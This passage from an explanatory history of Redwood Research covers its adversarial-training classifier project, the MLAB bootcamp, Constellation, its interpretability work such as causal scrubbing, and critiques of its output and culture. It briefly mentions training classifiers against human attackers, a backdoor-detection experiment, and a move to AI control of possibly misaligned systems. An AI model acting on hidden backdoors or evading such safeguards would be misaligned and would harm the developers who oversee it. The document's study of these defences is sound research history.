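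Redwood thought its own mistakes might explain the result, so it did not treat the project as evidence that adversarial training could not work. A later reviewer on LessWrong praised the correction and thought Redwood had not overstated its results in this way again.

### Could Redwood have known?

In March 2023, anonymous critics called the failure "wholly unsurprising". Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers from adversarial attacks, with little success. Even the best-defended classifiers were right less than half the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, when an attacker made barely visible changes to the pictures. Redwood's task was harder because its attackers could write anything they liked. The critics therefore thought Redwood should have read more of the literature first.

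This record was a good reason to doubt that Redwood would produce an unbeatable classifier, but a weaker reason not to try. After Steinhardt challenged them, the critics said they did not object to the choice of problem. Redwood's task was also easier in one respect than those in most earlier research, because Redwood could reject a large share of harmless sentences with almost no downside.

Steinhardt criticised the project's execution. He thought Redwood had been slow to change its methods and had tried to do two ambitious things at once, by letting attackers use any text and by choosing a kind of failure that only people could recognise. Redwood cared mainly about the unrestricted attacks, so he thought it should have started with the simplest possible task, one that didn't require human judgement.

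Ziegler told Filan that the project included human judgement because researchers would eventually have to deal with failures that no computer program can define. He added that researchers with an automatic check would be tempted to use it far more often than they could use human judgement. But human judgement made every round of the project slow and expensive. After the paper, Redwood switched to simple tasks that a computer could check, such as whether every bracket in a string had a partner. Steinhardt said that this work made less progress than the team had wanted, and that Redwood took several months to stop it when one or two should have been enough to decide.

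Shlegeris has become harsher about the project than Steinhardt was. In the 2026 podcast he said that it had gone "kind of surprisingly badly" and had little influence, despite resembling Anthropic's later work on constitutional classifiers. Both projects trained classifiers to withstand people trying to fool them, in Anthropic's case to stop people from getting dangerous answers out of its chatbots. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, whether Redwood's paper had helped, and Perez said it hadn't had much influence.

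Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed why. Redwood had studied an artificial kind of failure in a model that continued stories, a year before ChatGPT made people think of language models as something that answers questions. Later researchers also relied much more on AI to generate attacks and less on contractors. Greenblatt thought Redwood might have been able to write a version of the constitutional classifiers paper in 2022 or 2023, and that this could have been a huge success.

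Shlegeris now wishes Redwood had started with a one-month project. He thinks the team should have assumed its first machine learning paper would be bad, and made sure a bad paper would waste little time. Instead, the project's team grew for about six months before shrinking to four. He would also have published sooner, with a lower standard for success, and looked for small questions nobody had yet bothered to answer, of which there were plenty in 2021.

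The project's history supports him. Redwood had a working filter after seven weeks, and the months of adversarial training that followed did not measurably improve it on ordinary stories. A short paper on the filter could have shown that a strict threshold reduces quality only slightly, which was one of the project's clearest findings. It would have left open the question that first interested Christiano, which was how well the classifier held up after repeated attacks by people. But Redwood would have finished one project before taking up that question, and would have received outside criticism of its methods before spending most of a year on them.

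## What else did Redwood build, and why did it change direction?

While some of its staff worked on the injury classifier, Redwood trained newcomers to the field and ran an office for other organisations. It also took up a second kind of research, interpretability, which is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations.

### A bootcamp for alignment researchers

The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) was a three-week course in Berkeley that taught machine learning engineering to people interested in alignment. As Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed in their 2026 podcast, MLAB was modeled on App Academy, the coding bootcamp Shlegeris attended at 19. Many of his fellow students were trying to escape careers that had gone badly, and they worked extremely hard. Shlegeris wanted MLAB to have the same energy, with people nearby to help whenever someone got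 stuck. He said about 70% of the purpose was to help people who already wanted to work on AI safety get jobs and do them well. The rest was to interest people who would probably have done something else.

Shlegeris recalled that around 40 people came to the first course in December 2021, but Redwood's announcements from the time give a different date and number. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, from November 2021, gives dates of 3 to 22 January 2022 and an expected size of about 20 participants. According to *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, 28 people took part that January. The second course, due to start in August 2022, was planned for 40 people, so Shlegeris may have been thinking of that one.

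Applicants had to be strong programmers with about a year of university mathematics. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, and also had lectures and reading. In most exercises, they built something from scratch. In the first week they wrote an image recognition network and a simple copy of PyTorch, the software library that most machine learning researchers use. In the second week they built two well-known language models, BERT and GPT-2. The third week covered training on several machines at once, reinforcement learning and more interpretability. Those who could stay spent a fourth week on their own projects.

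Some participants were surprised that the course covered so little about alignment. Shlegeris thought alignment research on machine learning systems took the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems directly and apply the knowledge later.

Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first course, although about two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately. Greenblatt also came to Redwood through MLAB, after agreeing to write course material and teach. By 2023, three employees and two people on work trials at ARC Evals, a group at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, had come from Redwood or its courses. A member of the group called Redwood and its courses the group's biggest single source of staff.

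Shlegeris thinks perhaps most of MLAB's participants now work on AI safety, though he accepts that many would have done so anyway. One who might not have is a young trader who said during the course that he was very unlikely to give up his salary. He now works on safety at an AI company. ARENA, a later course for alignment engineers, took part of its curriculum from MLAB, and Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised a two-week version of MLAB in England.

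### Constellation

MLAB took place at Constellation, Redwood's shared office of about 30,000 square feet for people working on longtermist projects. Staff from MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the Alignment Research Center and Lightcone Infrastructure often worked there, as did some from OpenAI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Small organisations could use it instead of finding and running their own offices, which ARC Evals found very useful when it was starting out.

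The office may also have been part of Redwood's plan to influence AI companies. The anonymous *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* says that Redwood hoped to reach researchers at the big labs through personal relationships formed at Constellation, and was therefore less concerned about its public reputation.

Constellation has since separated from Redwood and belongs to an independent nonprofit, the Constellation Institute. It has kept growing. More than 100 people from dozens of organisations use it each week, according to its job advertisement *Head of Programs*.

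### Why interpretability?

In late 2021 Redwood's leaders decided the injury project had gone pretty well, a judgement Shlegeris now calls "perhaps a little premature". They split the research staff between adversarial training and interpretability.

Anthropic had shown them unpublished work in which Chris Olah and his collaborators tried to explain small language models by working out what their individual parts computed. It was later released as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Christiano thought it reasonable for Redwood to enter the field and suggested some first directions. Shlegeris also thought this kind of research suited him, because he considered himself better than most people in AI safety at coming up with mathematical concepts and experiments.

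He now regards that last reason as the worst part of the decision, because skill with mathematical concepts turned out not to be what interpretability research most needed. He also thinks that he and Greenblatt are best at working out what to do when an AI company is in a hurry and safety researchers have few resources. Ambitious interpretability makes little use of that skill because it aims to understand models well enough that developers could simply check whether an AI was plotting against them.

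### How a model picks the right name

Redwood's best-known interpretability result came from *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 paper by Rowan Wang and colleagues. They studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model usually gives the right answer, "Mary".

Wang and his colleagues traced this ability to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one word in a text to another. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer the model away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name into the answer. The researchers tested this explanation by interfering with the heads and watching how the answers changed. The tests largely supported it but revealed gaps.

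Shlegeris had encouraged Wang to find the biggest circuit ever. A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour. Shlegeris thinks the paper helped the field, at least by showing that interpretability would sometimes be messier than researchers hoped.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers who explain part of a model need to know how good the explanation is. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues observed that there had been little work on this question and proposed a general test.

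A model processes text by computing a long series of numbers, called activations. Any explanation of the model implies that some of these activations could change without affecting the result. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a method to test the explanation by replacing those activations with ones from other inputs and checking whether the model still behaves the same.

One of Redwood's test cases was a small model that judged whether the brackets in a string were balanced. Suppose a researcher claims that one part of this model only checks whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Then, when the model reads "(())", giving that part the activations it would have had for "))((" should do no harm, since both strings contain two of each. If the model starts making mistakes, that part was doing something the researcher had missed. Causal scrubbing makes many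 such random replacements, everywhere the explanation allows them.

Redwood usually reported the result as the percentage of loss recovered. Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are, so lower is better. If *L* is the model's normal loss, *S* its loss after the replacements and *R* its loss when researchers match its predictions with the wrong inputs at random, the score is

(*R* − *S*) / (*R* − *L*) × 100%.

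For example, if *L* is 3, *R* is 5 and *S* is 4, the explanation recovers half of the loss. A bad explanation can still get a perfect score. The claim that every activation matters scores 100% because there is nothing to replace, but it explains nothing. It is therefore hardest to get a high score with an explanation that makes specific claims.

Redwood applied causal scrubbing to several explanations that researchers had already published or come to accept. Shlegeris gave no figures in the podcast, but he recalled that the scores were "pretty unimpressive" and that this shook his team because they had thought some of the explanations were good. Redwood's main write-up covered two cases, the bracket model and induction, which is a language model's ability to continue a pattern it has already seen in the same text. In both cases, Redwood used the test to refine an explanation as well as to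 grade it.

### "Is" or "was"?

Greenblatt's own research, most of which Redwood never published, suggested the same conclusion. He studied how language models with two to four layers compute whether "is" or "was" is more likely to be the next word. He chose this behavior because it makes a relatively large difference to how well a model predicts text, though he didn't expect it to be easy to explain.

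He rewrote the model as a sum. The first terms showed how each earlier word affected the prediction by itself, the next showed the effects of pairs of words, and so on. He then read a large amount of web text to work out what each term was doing, and found many small rules. For instance, a word might make the model more likely to predict "is", with a stronger effect if the word had a capital letter, while another term subtracted some of that effect. He could list such rules, but he saw no simple way to write them all down and no obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions from them without training another model.

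Greenblatt concluded that interpretability researchers were often misled by their choice of examples. They picked behaviours that were easy to explain, found a mechanism, and showed that interfering with the mechanism changed the model's answers. This proves that the mechanism contributes to the behaviour, but many smaller ones may together matter more. He thought researchers should say how much of the behaviour their explanation covered.

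He based this on small models, some with an unusual design that made the sums easier to compute, and he said the results might not fully carry over to larger ones. Most of the work is unpublished, so other researchers cannot check it. But his point about partial explanations does not depend on the details, and the low scores from causal scrubbing are what one would expect if he was right.

### Doubts during REMIX

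In the winter of 2022 to 2023 Redwood ran REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, which brought 30 to 50 junior researchers to Berkeley for a short time to try out its methods. The programme stopped for a week's holiday partway through, in about December. Shlegeris remembers walking around the empty classroom where he had been giving talks, wondering whether this kind of research deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and growing more and more sceptical.

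Greenblatt recalled that he and his colleagues had become much more pessimistic before REMIX began. They felt that they were not advancing the field and that it was less advanced than they had believed. Papers had given them the impression that researchers understood models better than they did, though Greenblatt acknowledged that he and his colleagues might have read the papers carelessly.

The two men also asked which safety problems could only be solved by looking inside a model. For almost every specific problem, they found an easier approach without ambitious interpretability. Even where access to a model's activations would help, the obvious first project rarely required an explanation that a person could understand. Redwood's next experiments gave them more reason for doubt. Around early 2023, it tried to detect backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) and found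 that simple methods worked better than sophisticated ones partly inspired by causal scrubbing.

Other researchers knew about many of the same difficulties but carried on, partly, Shlegeris thinks, because of temperament. He and Greenblatt had hoped to explain "is" and "was" and were annoyed when they couldn't, whereas someone like Nanda would look for a project that could show something good. Shlegeris now believes that interpretability may be worth doing for more modest reasons, but that Redwood should not have done it. Given that it did, he wishes it had worked like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things and reporting whatever was interesting. Greenblatt broadly agrees about the past but worries that Redwood has since become too reluctant to attempt ambitious research.

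### Was the output worth the money?

The March 2023 critique came out as Redwood was leaving interpretability. Its authors included two technical AI safety researchers, one with more than four years' experience, and they stayed anonymous because they thought signing it would be professionally unwise. One response, *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, objected that people have a right to face their accusers. This objection matters more for the critics' claims about unpublished work and working conditions than for their judgements of published research, which readers can check.

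The critics found Redwood's output underwhelming for its budget. Conferences had accepted only two of its papers, the ones on injuries and names. The critics admired the second but thought it no more impressive than two recent papers done mostly by a pair of independent researchers and a pair of doctoral students. They also pointed to Sergey Levine's robotics and machine learning group at Berkeley, which had published five papers of similar quality in 2022 on a much smaller budget, though with at least as many people.

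Nanda, who had led one of the papers in this comparison, thought the comparison was unfair to Redwood. He thought causal scrubbing was probably as good as the paper on names and had influenced other interpretability teams. Thomas called causal scrubbing Redwood's most significant output, substantially more important than the paper on names. The critics agreed that causal scrubbing was more novel and addressed an important problem, but were unsure whether it would lead to a practical solution.

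Redwood never published a significant part of its research. Some of the critics had seen unpublished work and thought it generally worse than what Redwood had released. Much of what it did publish appeared only on the Alignment Forum, which few machine learning researchers outside the AI safety community read. The critics understood that Redwood meant many projects mainly to guide its own strategy and did not want to add weak papers to the field. But they estimated that writing up a project takes only 10% to 20% of the effort, and argued that other labs could use the results to set their own priorities. Greenblatt's study is a good example. Shlegeris said in 2026 that Greenblatt understood language models better than most interpretability researchers did, yet few people knew he had worked on the subject.

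The critics were harshest about REMIX. They had heard that many of its projects failed for lack of proper supervision, and they noted that Redwood planned to continue this line of research for no more than another six months. They estimated that 25% to 30% of Redwood's spending had gone to expanding projects such as REMIX before Redwood had a research plan it was confident in, but they did not show how they reached this figure. Greenblatt's account on the podcast supports the broader complaint. He said the leaders had lost much of their confidence in the research before the junior researchers arrived.

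Thomas agreed that Redwood produced too little. He blamed this largely on how Redwood was organised and on inexperienced management strained by rapid growth. He wanted a smaller, more stable team, and felt much better about Redwood's position than he had six months earlier.

### Departures and working conditions

According to the critics, about ten people had left Redwood by March 2023, some in several rounds of layoffs and others by choice. They included two of the causal scrubbing report's eight authors. The critics said that Redwood had dismissed several people each time it changed its research direction. They did not say how many of those who left were researchers. Ten people would be a large loss for the research team but a smaller one for the whole organisation, which was more than twice the team's size.

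The more serious allegations came from private conversations. The critics had heard that Redwood dismissed several people, sometimes with little warning, after a personal difficulty or a conflict at work had made them temporarily less productive. They described a high rate of burnout and work trials that lasted for months. They also knew of at least four people who had left Redwood, thought about leaving or turned down work there because of the culture and the shortage of women.

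Several complaints were about Constellation. More than ten people told the critics they felt pressure there to conform or to defer to funders and senior figures, for example in lunch conversations. Between five and ten said people in and around the office saw them more as potential partners than as colleagues. One reader objected that every organisation puts some pressure on its members, and the critics conceded that the complaint was vague. They also withdrew a claim about unwanted flirting after learning that the incident had happened elsewhere. The member of ARC Evals who had praised MLAB wrote that, as a woman, she felt very comfortable at Constellation and had never felt she had to defer to anyone, but added that she could be oblivious to things that bothered other people.

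Two people who had worked for Redwood described their experiences in the comments. One, also anonymous, said they had expected the job to be awesome but found it awful, mainly for the reasons the critics gave. The other had learned from an automated email that their short contract was over, then wrote to several staff members and got no reply. After talking to Shlegeris, this person attributed this to a communication problem.

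Redwood told the critics privately that it disagreed with their claim that its leaders did not prioritize culture. In public, Thomas said he felt bad that the rapid growth had contributed to some people having "an unexpectedly bad experience". A reader asked him whether Redwood had ever dismissed anyone for losing productivity after a personal crisis, and whether it gave warnings first, but he does not seem to have replied. Zito, who helped run Constellation, said he cared a lot about making it welcoming and asked people to send him their complaints. The critics had heard that Redwood was already changing who managed the researchers and planned to give people two months' notice or feedback before letting them go. This does not show how common the bad experiences were, but the public replies did not deny the individual cases.

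Thomas stepped down as chief executive after two years and became chair of Redwood's board and head of Constellation. Shlegeris later took over as chief executive. During 2023 Redwood moved into what it called AI control, research on limiting the harm that AI systems can do even if they are misaligned and working against their developers.
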